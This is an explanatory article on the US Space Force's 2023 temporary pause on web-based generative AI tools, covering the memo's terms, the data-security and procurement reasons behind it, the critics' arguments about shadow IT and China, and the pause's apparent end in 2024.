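# The US Space Force's 2023 pause on generative AI tools and how it ended

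## What did the September 2023 memo forbid?

On 29 September 2023 Lisa Costa, the chief technology and innovation officer of the US Space Force, told the service's members to stop using web-based generative AI tools on government systems or with government data unless they had approval. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code from a prompt. OpenAI had released the best-known example, ChatGPT, ten months earlier. The Space Force called the order a "strategic pause" to protect data while it decided how to use the technology, though much of the press called it a ban.

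Bloomberg, whose reporters had seen the memo, made the pause public twelve days later, on 11 October, and a Space Force spokesperson confirmed to them that the document was authentic. The trade publication Inside Defense credited Reuters with the first report, but the Reuters story, *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT* (Roulette, 2023), credits Bloomberg. The memo's full text is not public, so its terms are known from what several newsrooms quoted and paraphrased, and the paraphrases do not always agree.

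### Who gave the order, and to whom

The Space Force is a separate branch of the armed services within the Department of the Air Force, much as the Marine Corps is within the Department of the Navy. Costa addressed the memo to the "Guardian Workforce", so it applied to civilian as well as military personnel. The Space Force calls both groups Guardians and counted more than 14,000 of them in fiscal year 2023.

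Costa had been the service's first permanent chief technology and innovation officer, or CTIO, since August 2021, after almost three years as chief information officer of US Special Operations Command. According to her Space Force biography, she was responsible for technology strategy and policy, meeting the service's information technology needs and managing its data. Her job therefore covered rules about which software Guardians could use and what they could type into it.

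These tools run on their companies' servers. When a user types a prompt in a browser, it goes to those servers, where a large language model (LLM), trained on vast amounts of text to predict and generate more of it, writes the reply. Anything a Guardian pasted into a public chatbot therefore left the government's systems.

### Rules already in force

Military rules on sensitive information applied to chatbots before any rule was written specifically for them. The main one concerns controlled unclassified information, or CUI. The glossary of the DCSA, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency, defines CUI as unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. *Large Language Models*, by the Air Force lawyer DeLaCerda, lists legal documents, law enforcement reports, and personnel, financial and health records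 among the kinds that military legal offices handle every day. A Defense Department instruction of March 2020 lets personnel do business involving CUI only on the department's own systems or on approved contractor systems. An ordinary ChatGPT account is neither, so a Guardian who pasted CUI into one was already breaking the rules before the pause.

Systems also need permission to run on government networks, through a formal decision called an authority to operate, or ATO. The senior official who signs an ATO also explicitly accepts the risk, according to *authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from NIST, the federal standards institute. Such permissions come with limits on data. In July 2023, for example, a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg that defense agencies could temporarily authorize Ask Sage, a commercial generative AI platform for government users, but only for unclassified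 information that was releasable to the public.

The Pentagon sorts data in cloud services by numbered impact levels, which are defined in its cloud security guide. Level 2 covers public information and some other unclassified material that is not controlled unclassified information (CUI). Level 4 covers CUI. Impact Level 5, or IL5, covers CUI that needs more protection than Level 4 provides, as well as unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. A service cleared for one level may also handle data from lower levels.

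By September 2023 the Department of the Air Force also had a memo specifically about LLMs. Its acquisition rules link to the memo in a short subpart, *Use of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, and the file name includes the words "Informational Memo" and a signing date of 22 June 2023. The link leads to an internal military site, and the rules do not describe the memo's contents, but a good guess is that it reminded staff of rules they already knew. Seven weeks before the signing date, Lauren Knausenberger, then the Air Force's chief information officer, described guidance in preparation as "guardrails for reminding people things that they already know", such as not sharing CUI with unclassified products like ChatGPT, according to Defense One's *Air Force Is Working on Rules for Using ChatGPT* (2023). The acquisition rules list the June memo next to the CUI instruction, which fits that description.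 If the memo was such a reminder, Costa's order went much further.

On 10 August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Task Force Lima, a group charged with developing, evaluating, recommending and monitoring generative AI across the department. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hicks put the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) in charge. The group was to speed up promising projects, join scattered research efforts into one community, and educate the workforce. It was also to advise the bodies that make policy, while the individual services went on writing their own rules. Navy guidance issued on 6 September 2023, as DeLaCerda notes, recommended against commercial LLMs for any operational use, even where no CUI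 was involved. Task Force Lima lasted until the end of 2024, when CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) recommended closing it as an independent unit and spreading its work among permanent offices.

Costa mentioned a task force in the memo, but press accounts of it conflict. Roulette reported that Costa's office "had formed" a generative AI task force with other Pentagon offices. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, whose author had also obtained the memo, reported that Costa's office was taking part in Task Force Lima. The magazine's version is almost certainly right, because the announcement by CDAO (2023) lists the military services among Lima's members, and Hicks had founded the group seven weeks before Costa wrote the memo. Reuters described the task force as seeking to use the technology in a "responsible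 and strategic manner", and the magazine described it as seeking to do so "responsibly and strategically", which suggests that both were quoting the same passage of the memo.

### The terms

The broadest prohibition concerned data. According to Bloomberg, Costa paused the use of any government data in web-based generative AI tools, whereas the older rule protected CUI, a defined category. A training schedule or staff meeting agenda may contain no CUI, but it is government data on any ordinary reading, so after 29 September a Guardian could not paste it into a chatbot from any computer.

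Separately, Costa wrote that the tools "are not authorized" on government systems unless someone has specifically approved them. This rule applied whatever the user typed, so a Guardian who asked ChatGPT for a recipe on an office computer without approval broke it even if the request disclosed nothing.

Roulette reported that the CTIO's office had to give formal approval. Bloomberg and Reuters describe this exception as covering the use of the tools on government systems, while Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as covering the use of government data. The two versions are easy to reconcile, because permission to run a tool at work would not help much without permission to enter some work data. The CTIO could probably lift either ban, or both, for a particular tool and purpose.

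Decrypt, a news site that covers technology and cryptocurrency, reported two narrower restrictions. Guardians were not to link personal accounts on these services to their official identity or accept a service's terms of use without a review. The terms of use set out what a company may do with users' prompts. DeLaCerda points out that some LLM developers add prompts to their training data, that OpenAI lets users opt out of this, and that a company can change its terms later. A Guardian who clicked "accept" might be agreeing to all of that on the government's behalf. Costa also cited procurement requirements as a concern, and reviewing terms before agreeing to them is an ordinary part of procurement.

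Costa also planned to release new guidance within 30 days, by 29 October 2023. The service's spokesperson, Major Tanya Downsworth, told Air & Space Forces Magazine only that the CTIO intended to speed up specific guidance for the Space Force, "possibly" within 30 days of the memo. Nothing in the reported terms ended the pause if Costa missed that target.

The accounts differ most on how far the ban reached. Bloomberg describes a bar on using the tools with government data and another on using them on government systems, while Roulette mentions only government computers. Air & Space Forces Magazine opens its story with a broader ban on using the tools "for official purposes". That wording would stop a Guardian at home from using a private laptop to ask a chatbot about orbital mechanics before a briefing. Bloomberg's account would allow it, because the question involves no government data or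 systems. Bloomberg's version deserves more weight because its story sets out the two bars separately and quotes the memo on one of them, whereas "official purposes" is the magazine's own summary. The magazine also refers to government data when it describes the memo's contents.

The pause also applied only to "web-based" tools. Read literally, that wording excludes a model running on a closed military network. The pause did cover products made for the government, and it stopped about 500 Guardians from using one of them, Ask Sage, according to its founder.

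Costa's order restricted generative AI and LLMs. No reported term covered other kinds of AI, such as software that sorts images or tracks objects in orbit, and trials of generative AI could go ahead with approval. Costa did not write as an opponent of the technology, which she predicted would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce".

### Three cases

A supervisor who used a chatbot on an office computer to help write a subordinate's performance review would violate both of the memo's main prohibitions, because the tool is not approved for government systems and the facts in the review are government data. On a home computer, only the prohibition on entering government data would apply. Personnel records are also a recognized kind of controlled unclassified information (CUI), so this use was already forbidden before the pause.

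The supervisor could not have complied with the pause by first deleting the name and identifying details, because an anonymous account of a Guardian's work is still government data. DeLaCerda, discussing the same approach in legal work, gives two other reasons to doubt it: the line between protected and unprotected information is often unclear, and removing more details makes the answer less useful, which tempts the user to put them back.

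None of the reported terms forbade a Guardian from using a private account on a private device at home to plan a holiday or write a wedding speech. Even the widest paraphrase, a ban on use for "official purposes", would not cover this. But registering the account with a military email address would most likely have broken the term about official identity, even if every prompt concerned the holiday. Pasting in any work material would also have broken the terms, because the bar on government data applied on private devices too.

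The last case is a unit that wanted to test whether a chatbot could summarize its maintenance reports. Under the pause, the unit needed formal approval from the CTIO's office before anyone logged in from a government computer or entered a report. Someone also had to review the provider's terms of use before anyone accepted them. The older rules still applied. If the reports contained CUI, a cloud tool needed authorization at Impact Level 4 or 5, which the CTIO's approval of a trial would not by itself have provided. A unit that could not meet that standard might have run a smaller test on material already cleared for public release.

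Downsworth told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Space Force would encourage pilot programs to gather data for later decisions and would study ways to manage the risks. But the reported terms included no criteria for approving a unit's proposal and no deadline for the CTIO's office to answer.

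## Why did the Space Force stop the tools?

Roulette reports that Costa's memo attributed the pause to "data aggregation risks", the danger that pieces of information that are harmless separately could reveal something sensitive when combined. According to Bloomberg, Costa also cited concerns over cybersecurity, data handling and procurement requirements, without explaining them further. Downsworth, the service's spokesperson, called the pause "a temporary measure to protect the data of our service and Guardians".

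Other military guidance, federal contract law and officials who dealt with the same tools explain more fully how a chatbot could cause such harm. Some of that material dates from after the memo. Costa's office probably had similar mechanisms in mind, but that is an inference.

### Where a prompt goes

If a Guardian asks ChatGPT to shorten a trip report, a copy of the report normally stays on OpenAI's servers as part of the user's chat history.

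The Navy had raised this problem a few weeks before Costa did. Jane Rathbun, its acting chief information officer, wrote in September 2023 that LLMs were an operational security risk because they save every prompt, according to Federal News Network. Stars and Stripes (2025) quotes the Navy memo's warning that entering proprietary or sensitive information "could lead to an inadvertent release of sensitive or classified information".

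The service around the model saves the prompt, and the model itself changes only if the company later trains it on the conversation. Information can leak in either case. DeLaCerda explains that the risk from stored prompts depends on how well the company protects them, who can read them in the normal course of business, and whether the company sells or transfers them to others. For example, shortly after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek launched in the United States in January 2025, researchers found a security gap that exposed more than a million records to the public, including text that users had typed. This happened more than a year after Costa's memo, so it cannot have prompted the pause.

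Data could also leak if a model is trained on what users type. DeLaCerda says one user's input could theoretically turn up in an answer to another user, but that the risk is smaller when a company does most of the training before it opens the model to the public. In DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*, Captain M. Xavier Lugo, the Navy officer who led Task Force Lima, said that the world was "still trying to learn" how far someone could extract earlier prompts by questioning a model.

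The stored copy of the prompts looks like the greater danger. A thief who gets into the database can read them word for word, perhaps with account names attached. Someone questioning a model would probably get only fragments and couldn't be sure which were real.

The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, had already acted on this worry in June 2023, when it told its employees and contractors to limit their use of these tools. Cooper (2023) reported that it did so because LLMs might leak government information to unauthorized platforms.

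### How harmless facts add up

The older rules on classified information and CUI already covered the most obvious leaks. Aggregation is harder to control because each item may be harmless on its own.

In an invented example, a Space Force squadron runs a satellite that watches for missile launches, with a second satellite as backup. On Monday, a sergeant asks a chatbot to turn next month's shift roster into a table, and the roster shows only one technician on duty overnight on the 14th. On Wednesday, a civilian colleague asks the same chatbot to polish an email about the ground antenna, which will be off for maintenance from 1 to 5 a.m. on the 14th. On Friday, an officer pastes in a status note that lists the backup satellite as out of service until the 20th.

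Even if none of the three prompts is classified or CUI, anyone who reads them all learns that the squadron will receive no warning from either satellite for four hours on a known night, and that only one person will be there if something else breaks. The roster, the email and the note would have stayed in separate places on government systems if the three Guardians hadn't used the chatbot. Now one company holds all of them, though none of the Guardians meant to combine them.

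American secrecy rules have long covered this effect. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standard for classification and that no item reveals alone. The military calls this classification by compilation.

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) limits this rule. Officials should not classify a collection merely because it is large. They must be able to describe the damage to national security, and the combination must reveal something new. The three prompts in the example would probably qualify, because none of them reveals the gap in coverage on its own. Storing a thousand unrelated prompts on one server would not be enough by itself. Unclassified information may also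 meet the criteria for CUI when combined, according to the same manual.

At a Pentagon symposium in February 2024, an audience member asked Lugo how Task Force Lima was handling the risk that unclassified data could add up to something classified. Lugo said he "can't officially say if it's a problem yet", but he could theorize "pretty confidently" that this can happen. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) quotes his example of combining several small pieces of operational information until "you actually know where a particular unit is going to be, and when". He also gave maintenance manuals as an example. He said the problem existed before generative AI, but LLMs can combine material much faster and have far more of it to draw on. He also doubted whether anyone could trust a model's apparent discovery of a secret, since it might not be real.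 His task force was writing a guide to classification for LLMs.

Costa probably barred all government data, when the older rule protected only CUI, because of the risk of aggregation. A Guardian can confirm that a document isn't CUI without knowing whether it would become sensitive when combined with what colleagues have already typed into the same service.

Federal News Network reported an even wider ban. It said a Space Force memo, presumably Costa's, prohibited generative AI for any work publication, even when the user entered only publicly accessible information. Aggregation is a weaker reason for going that far, because an adversary can already collect public documents and would learn only which ones Guardians were asking about, and why.

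The problem remains even if the chatbot runs on a military network. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), which covers the department's own experimental chatbot, warns that combining data can make it more sensitive and gives "classification by compilation" as an example. That chatbot was approved to handle controlled unclassified information but not classified information. If a user's harmless documents added up to a secret, the secret would be on a system not approved to hold it, even though no outside company was involved.

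### Clicking "accept"

The procurement concern applies even to free chatbot accounts, because anyone who opens one agrees to the company's terms of service. American courts generally treat clicking "I agree" as consent to a contract, whether or not the user has read it.

The government ran into this problem with social media more than a decade before the pause. Commerce Department employees had registered with free photo libraries and a paid video service whose terms contained an indemnity, a promise to cover the company's losses, without limit, if the customer's use of the service led to a claim. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal employees from committing the government to spend money that Congress has not provided, and no one can be certain that Congress has provided enough to cover an unlimited promise.

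*Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that an employee with authority to sign contracts for the government violates the Antideficiency Act by accepting such terms. Employees with this authority can include those who hold a government purchase card. The agency must report the violation to the President and Congress, and an employee who broke the law knowingly and willfully may face criminal penalties. An employee without that authority makes an "unauthorized commitment" but does not violate the Act, because accepting the terms creates no obligation for the government. In both cases, the indemnity is unenforceable against the United States.

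In 2013 the Defense Department and two other agencies added a standard clause to federal contracts to deal with the problem. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013) strikes unlawful indemnities from a supplier's terms and provides that clicking "I agree" does not bind the government to them. The agencies' notice of the change, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Terms of Service and Open-Ended Indemnification* (2013), also applied the clause automatically to very small purchases, including those made with a purchase card. The clause did not address automatically renewing subscriptions, which, according to the notice, can commit the government to paying before Congress has provided the money.

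By 2023, then, a Guardian was unlikely to expose the government to unlimited liability by signing up for ChatGPT. But the 2013 clause covers services that the government acquires under a contract, and a Guardian who opens a personal account has no such contract. The clause also voids only indemnities, so it does not affect terms that let the company keep prompts or train on them.

A contracting officer buying a chatbot for the whole Space Force could negotiate those terms or choose another supplier, while a single user signing up alone can only accept them or leave. Costa's procurement concern was probably mainly about this difference. The memo's reported requirement to review a service's terms before accepting them resembles White House guidance from April 2013, which told agencies to consult their lawyers about such terms and to check a list of social media services whose terms were compatible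 with federal law.

### Whether the answers were reliable

When Air & Space Forces Magazine asked the Pentagon about the pause, a spokesperson repeated the concern about sensitive data and raised another about the "traceability and validity of answers provided by LLMs". An answer is traceable if the reader can find out where it came from, and valid if it is correct.

LLMs have trouble with both because they produce text that is likely to follow from the prompt, and likely text can be false. An article published by Air University, the Air Force's center for military education, quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor on this. She argues that ChatGPT is working as designed when it makes things up, because it is built to produce "outputs that are statistically plausible". If an answer cites no source, the reader has nothing to check it against.

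To guard against errors, Rathbun's Navy memo required users to check facts and sources, and to test any AI-written code away from working systems before using it. A careful reader can catch a false statement before it reaches a commander, but checking the answer can't prevent a leak, which happens when the user sends the prompt. None of the press accounts of Costa's memo lists accuracy among her reasons, and a worry about accuracy alone would hardly have required a ban on entering government data.

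### How the Space Force later remembered it

At an industry conference in February 2025, Seth Whitworth, a senior official in the Space Force's cyber and data office, recalled "a whole lot of unknowns" and a "fear that data would leak" behind the decision (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*, 2025). At the time of the pause, the service was promoting itself as the innovative branch of the military.

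Whitworth was speaking almost a year and a half after the memo, to an audience interested in the service's progress since then. Even so, the recollection fits the 2023 statements about protecting data. It also suggests that Costa explained so little because the Space Force did not yet know how large the risks were.

The article gives a different reason, that the Space Force was alarmed to find Guardians using tools that had not been rigorously tested or proven safe and reliable. It does not attribute this to Whitworth or anyone else. The part about safety may be a fair paraphrase of the cybersecurity concern, but the part about reliability is closer to what the Pentagon spokesperson said in 2023 than to anything reported from Costa's memo.

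None of these accounts reports that a Guardian leaked anything through a chatbot. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Guardians had used his platform for six months with no reported security incidents, though he was defending his own product and his claim did not cover ChatGPT. The Debrief (2023) mentions a leak in its story on the pause, but the leaker was Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, and the story does not connect his case with a chatbot. The Space Force might have kept an incident secret or failed to notice one, but the public evidence suggests that the pause was a precaution.

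Costa also expected the tools to be useful, which explains why she ordered a pause and not a permanent ban. She wrote that generative AI would "undoubtedly revolutionize our workforce" and help Guardians "operate at speed".

Others in the Pentagon kept using the tools despite the same risks. After Task Force Lima began work, the department issued interim guidance that urged its components to document the risks of each use and justify those they accepted, "rather than enforcing outright bans", as a spokesperson told DefenseScoop. Personnel could enter material into public chatbots if it was approved for public release. Lugo thought the public tools were useful for first drafts and saw no need for blanket restrictions on access. But the department also encouraged the individual services to set stricter rules, so the Space Force could keep its pause.

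## What did critics say, and how strong was their case?

Nicolas Chaillan is the only critic named in the early coverage of the pause. He is a former Air Force official whose company, Ask Sage, lost Space Force users because of the pause. He argued that his product was already secure and approved, that the pause would push Guardians onto their own devices, and that delay would help China.

### How a pause became a ban

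After Bloomberg's report of 11 October 2023, Reuters and the defense press published their own stories, which general technology sites rewrote. The coverage used the word "ban" from the start. Bloomberg Law's *Space Force Pauses Generative AI Based on Security Concerns* (2023) has "pauses" in the headline and "temporarily banned" in the first sentence. Roulette mixed the two terms in the same way.

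Later headlines dropped more of the detail. Tech.co's *US Space Force Bans AI Tools Like ChatGPT Over Security Fears* omits "temporarily" from the headline but includes it in the first sentence. Giant Freakin Robot's *Space Force Bans Guardians From Using AI* omits both "temporarily" and "generative" from the headline, so someone who read nothing else might think the ban covered satellite-tracking software. HotHardware's *Why The US Space Force Just Issued A Temp Ban* describes a halt to "all use" of web-based AI tools and wrongly calls Ask Sage the Space Force's own platform.

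The order could fairly be called a "ban" for Guardians without approval, and "pause" was too mild a word because the order had no fixed end. But the headlines left out the exception for approved uses and the promise of pilot programs. Both matter in judging the critics, because an order that lets people apply for exceptions is easier to defend than a flat prohibition.

Many stories presented the Space Force as one more organization restricting chatbots. Tech.co compared it with Apple, Samsung and Verizon. Samsung acted after an employee leaked confidential information through ChatGPT, while Apple was worried that a leak might happen. The Space Force's case was closer to Apple's, since no leak by a Guardian is publicly known.

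Other parts of the government make a better comparison. In June 2023 the US House of Representatives allowed its offices to use only ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, and only for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data. The General Services Administration's limits, from the same month, were to expire on 30 June 2024, as Cooper reported. As far as its terms are known, Costa's order neither allowed any product nor set an end date.

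### Chaillan's expertise and his stake

Chaillan had been the first chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, so he knew how the department approves software and how long that takes. He resigned in 2021. According to Bloomberg, he criticized the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI and warned that the United States could fall behind China. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the final reason he left was a lack of funding for technology to link the services' sensors and weapons. Either way, he was criticizing the Pentagon's pace more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and before he had a chatbot to sell.

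By October 2023 he did have one. Ask Sage gave government users access to several companies' models through one service, and he told Bloomberg that some Defense Department users paid its $30 monthly fee themselves. He said the pause had affected at least 500 Guardians, and that more than 10,000 people elsewhere in the department, including 6,500 in the Air Force, were still using the platform. A Pentagon spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine the department could not verify the exact number of users.

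If Chaillan's count was right, fewer than 4 percent of Guardians used Ask Sage. At $30 a month each, they would have brought in about $180,000 a year. The company had much more to lose if the rest of the department copied the Space Force.

Later sales give an idea of how much. In May 2025 the Army gave Ask Sage a five-year, $49 million contract for a generative AI workspace, and the Pentagon's AI office soon added $10 million to extend it to other commands, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). The defense contractor BigBear.ai then bought the company for about $250 million, according to GovConWire's *BigBear.ai Completes Ask Sage Acquisition*. Chaillan was to become BigBear.ai's chief technology officer, Virginia Business reported.

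Chaillan has also objected to Pentagon AI adoption that competes with Ask Sage. In 2023 he speculated to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon might be planning to build its own tools, at "massive" cost to taxpayers. In 2026, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to a free platform for its staff, he called the move "stupid, wasteful and moronic", according to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*. Hunterbrook also had a financial interest, because an affiliate had bet against BigBear.ai's shares. Chaillan's arguments may still be right, but his claims about Ask Sage need independent support.

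### Was Ask Sage already approved?

Chaillan complained to Costa and several senior defense officials by email in September 2023. The memo is dated 29 September, so he either wrote on the 29th or 30th or already knew that it was coming. In the email, which Bloomberg's reporters saw, he argued that the Air Force had already "whitelisted" Ask Sage and approved it for use. The Space Force's spokesperson did not comment on the email when Bloomberg asked.

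Whitelisting a service usually means adding it to a list of permitted software or websites. That would let an airman open Ask Sage on an office computer, but it would not determine what information the airman could enter. Under the Pentagon's July 2023 statement, agencies could authorize Ask Sage only for publicly releasable information, and the company was still seeking authorization for controlled information.

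So Chaillan may have been right that Ask Sage had approval but overstated what the approval covered. He said it was helping users write reports. Many military reports contain material not cleared for public release, and a Guardian who put such material into Ask Sage would have exceeded the approval. The statement also allowed the services to authorize the platform but didn't require them to, so the Space Force could refuse.

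Chaillan told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had built Ask Sage on government clouds to meet every cybersecurity requirement. But Ask Sage still needed a separate authorization for controlled information, which it did not yet have.

About a year later, in September 2024, DefenseScoop reported that the Army was putting Ask Sage on its own cloud, where the company said it would be available up to Impact Level 5, the level for more sensitive kinds of CUI. Ask Sage then announced that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, had granted it a provisional authorization at that level, and that the Army, Air Force and Space Force had followed. In the announcement, Chaillan said military adoption of generative AI had lagged "because no vendor had achieved those levels of security compliance". That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 complaint. If no vendor met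 the standard before then, Costa had a good reason to keep controlled information out of all their tools, including Chaillan's.

Later approvals show he was right about where the product was heading. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* describes a system built on Ask Sage and accredited for CUI.

### Would Guardians turn to their phones?

Chaillan's most serious argument was that the pause would make data less safe. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Guardians who could not use a chatbot at work would open personal accounts on their own devices, creating "more shadow IT and more cyber risk". Shadow IT means tools people use for work without their organization's knowledge. The Space Force can log and block the sites a Guardian visits on an office computer, but not on a private phone.

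Using generative AI for work on a phone would still have broken the pause, but that doesn't answer Chaillan, because he was predicting that people would break the rule.

No public study measures what Guardians did during the pause. The nearest evidence from the military concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot. Defense Department employees used it on work computers for at least two days in January 2025 before the Pentagon began to block it, according to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Chaillan said thousands of others were using DeepSeek's model through Ask Sage, without connecting to Chinese servers. Evidently some military staff will try an unapproved tool even when an approved one exists. But they did so before anyone had blocked the site, so the episode does not show that bans cause staff to use unapproved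 tools.

Surveys find that civilian office workers often break their employers' rules on AI. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, including uploading sensitive company information to public tools. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* covers a 2026 survey by the software company PagerDuty, in which two in three office professionals said they had knowingly used AI tools that their employer did not permit. Many of their employers provided AI tools, but not the ones the workers wanted.

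These figures show that people break AI policies. They would support Chaillan only if they showed that people expose more data under a ban than without one, and neither survey makes that comparison.

Section, a company that sells AI training, comes closer. In its *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, 43 percent of knowledge workers at companies that banned AI said they used it regularly, compared with 64 percent at companies with no stated position. Section concludes that banning AI "doesn't work", but bans seem to work in part, since use was about a third lower at companies that had one. The average person who defied a ban would have to be about one and a half times as risky as the average user at a company with no stated position to cancel out that benefit. That is possible, since only 23 percent of the people using AI under a ban or without a policy had a paid tool, and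 free versions often give users less control over their data. The companies with bans may also differ from the others in ways that affect how much their staff use AI.

Larger surveys from Denmark also suggest that restrictions stop some people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. Among workers whose employer did not encourage chatbot use, provide a tool or offer training, about 41 percent had used a chatbot at work, compared with 93 percent where the employer did all three. The 41 percent figure does not measure the effect of a ban, because it covers both workplaces that prohibited chatbots and workplaces that left workers alone. But in their earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), people often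 said that employer restrictions held them back. By late 2024 only about 6 percent of employers still prohibited chatbots, mainly in jobs that involve sensitive data or demand great accuracy.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, includes people who secretly used generative AI at companies that banned it entirely. They did not want to lose the gain in productivity, which mattered more because of their disability. One participant with some supervisory duties had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' use when it seemed to improve the work. A Space Force supervisor could do the same, but uniformed Guardians, unlike office workers, risk military punishment if they disobey an order.

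Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for about four weeks in April 2023, which offers a test of what happens when access suddenly stops. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian software developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the block and fell back afterwards. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that output recovered quickly and that use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, increased. Guardians could have gotten around Costa's order much more easily, since they needed only a phone.

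The evidence makes it likely that some Guardians kept using chatbots privately, but not that the pause increased the total amount of data at risk. Chaillan's argument is strongest for the roughly 500 who were using Ask Sage. If some of them switched to free ChatGPT accounts, the pause moved their prompts from a service designed for government work to one that was not. Nobody has reported how many switched.

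### Would the delay help China?

"Clearly, this is going to put us years behind China," Chaillan wrote in the email to Costa. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that any delay was risky when the technology was changing so fast. The magazine added that Beijing hoped to lead in military uses of generative AI.

Taken literally, the claim is implausible. The pause covered one service of about 14,000 people and applied to web-based chatbots, which Guardians used mainly for office work, as far as anyone has reported. It did not stop the Air Force's 6,500 Ask Sage users or the CIA, which had developed its own generative AI tool. Costa had promised guidance within a month. Chaillan did not explain how a pause in using report-writing software would lead to years of military disadvantage.

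A more modest version of the critics' argument is reasonable. People learn what a chatbot is good for by using it, so a service that stops its early users loses what they would have learned. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall and other officials had suggested uses from buying equipment to planning missions, and someone has to try those before a commander can rely on them. The loss would grow with every month of the pause, and pilot programs could reduce it only if Costa's office approved them quickly.

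### Defenders, and a narrower alternative

Two analysts at the research company GlobalData defended the pause to Verdict. Will Tyson cited the risk from stored prompts and noted that the ban was temporary. David Bicknell called the decision "sensible" because military operations depend on space services, which makes those services attractive targets for cyberattacks. But the measures he recommended, such as building security into satellite designs and detecting intruders on spacecraft, would not stop a Guardian from entering a roster into ChatGPT.

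On 30 October 2023, a month after Costa's memo, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that discouraged federal agencies from "imposing broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI (GovInfo). Biden wanted agencies to limit specific services based on specific risk assessments, and to give staff secure tools at least for experiments and low-risk routine tasks. The resulting guidance was not to cover AI used as a component of a national security system, but an office chatbot would not usually be such a component. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

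The Army took a similar position. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, wrote in June 2024 that commanders "should encourage the use of Gen AI tools" for appropriate purposes, with only unclassified information, as *Army Advocates Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Soldiers* (2024) reports.

Both policies suggest a better criticism of the pause than most of Chaillan's. Costa treated Ask Sage and a free ChatGPT account alike. She could have allowed Ask Sage for publicly releasable material, where a leak would do little harm, and barred everything else. The 500 Guardians would have kept a tool that the Space Force could supervise, and they would have had less reason to use other AI tools on their phones.

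## How did the pause end, and what replaced the barred tools?

No public document gives the date the pause ended or confirms that the Space Force formally lifted it. Costa's promised guidance was due by late October 2023, but if her office issued it, the text never became public. The Department of the Air Force's web page of data and AI policies lists no notice lifting the order. One may still exist, because many documents on that page require a Common Access Card (CAC), the smart card that military staff and contractors use to log in to government systems.

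The first firm date is 10 June 2024, when Guardians gained access to an approved chatbot, a little over eight months after the memo.

### Clues to an end date

On 8 November 2023, ten days after the guidance was due, Costa spoke at a webinar of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force CTIO*, the service had "previously limited" the use of LLMs for official purposes. The article doesn't give an end date for the pause or quote Costa on one, so it is unclear whether the pause had ended, as the wording literally suggests, or whether "previously" means only that Costa had set the limit before the webinar. Her reported remarks dealt mostly with space operations, such as having computers label sensor data in real time, rather than chatbots on office computers.

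The pause probably outlasted the 30 days. DefenseScoop's *Space Force taking ‘cautious approach’ to AI, cyber officer says* mentions Pentagon guidance of 9 November, so the article appeared at least eleven days after Costa's deadline. It describes the service as still trying to "reel in" Guardians' use of LLMs. Colonel Zachary Warakomski, a senior cyber officer, told a conference that the service was taking "a little more cautious approach right now" and wanted to be "very clear" about how it would use AI.

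In April 2024 the Department of the Air Force sent its military and civilian staff a memo on where to learn about generative AI. The department's policy page also lists an undated guide to writing prompts, for members who use LLMs in non-combat work. Neither document shows that Guardians could use a chatbot yet. The guide suggests that the department allowed some people to use LLMs, but these could have been Air Force staff, whom the pause never covered.

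Costa retired from government in June 2024, the month the approved chatbot arrived. Her deputy, Colonel Nathan Iven, became acting CTIO, according to DefenseScoop's *Lisa Costa retires from position as top Space Force technology officer*. The report does not connect her departure with the pause.

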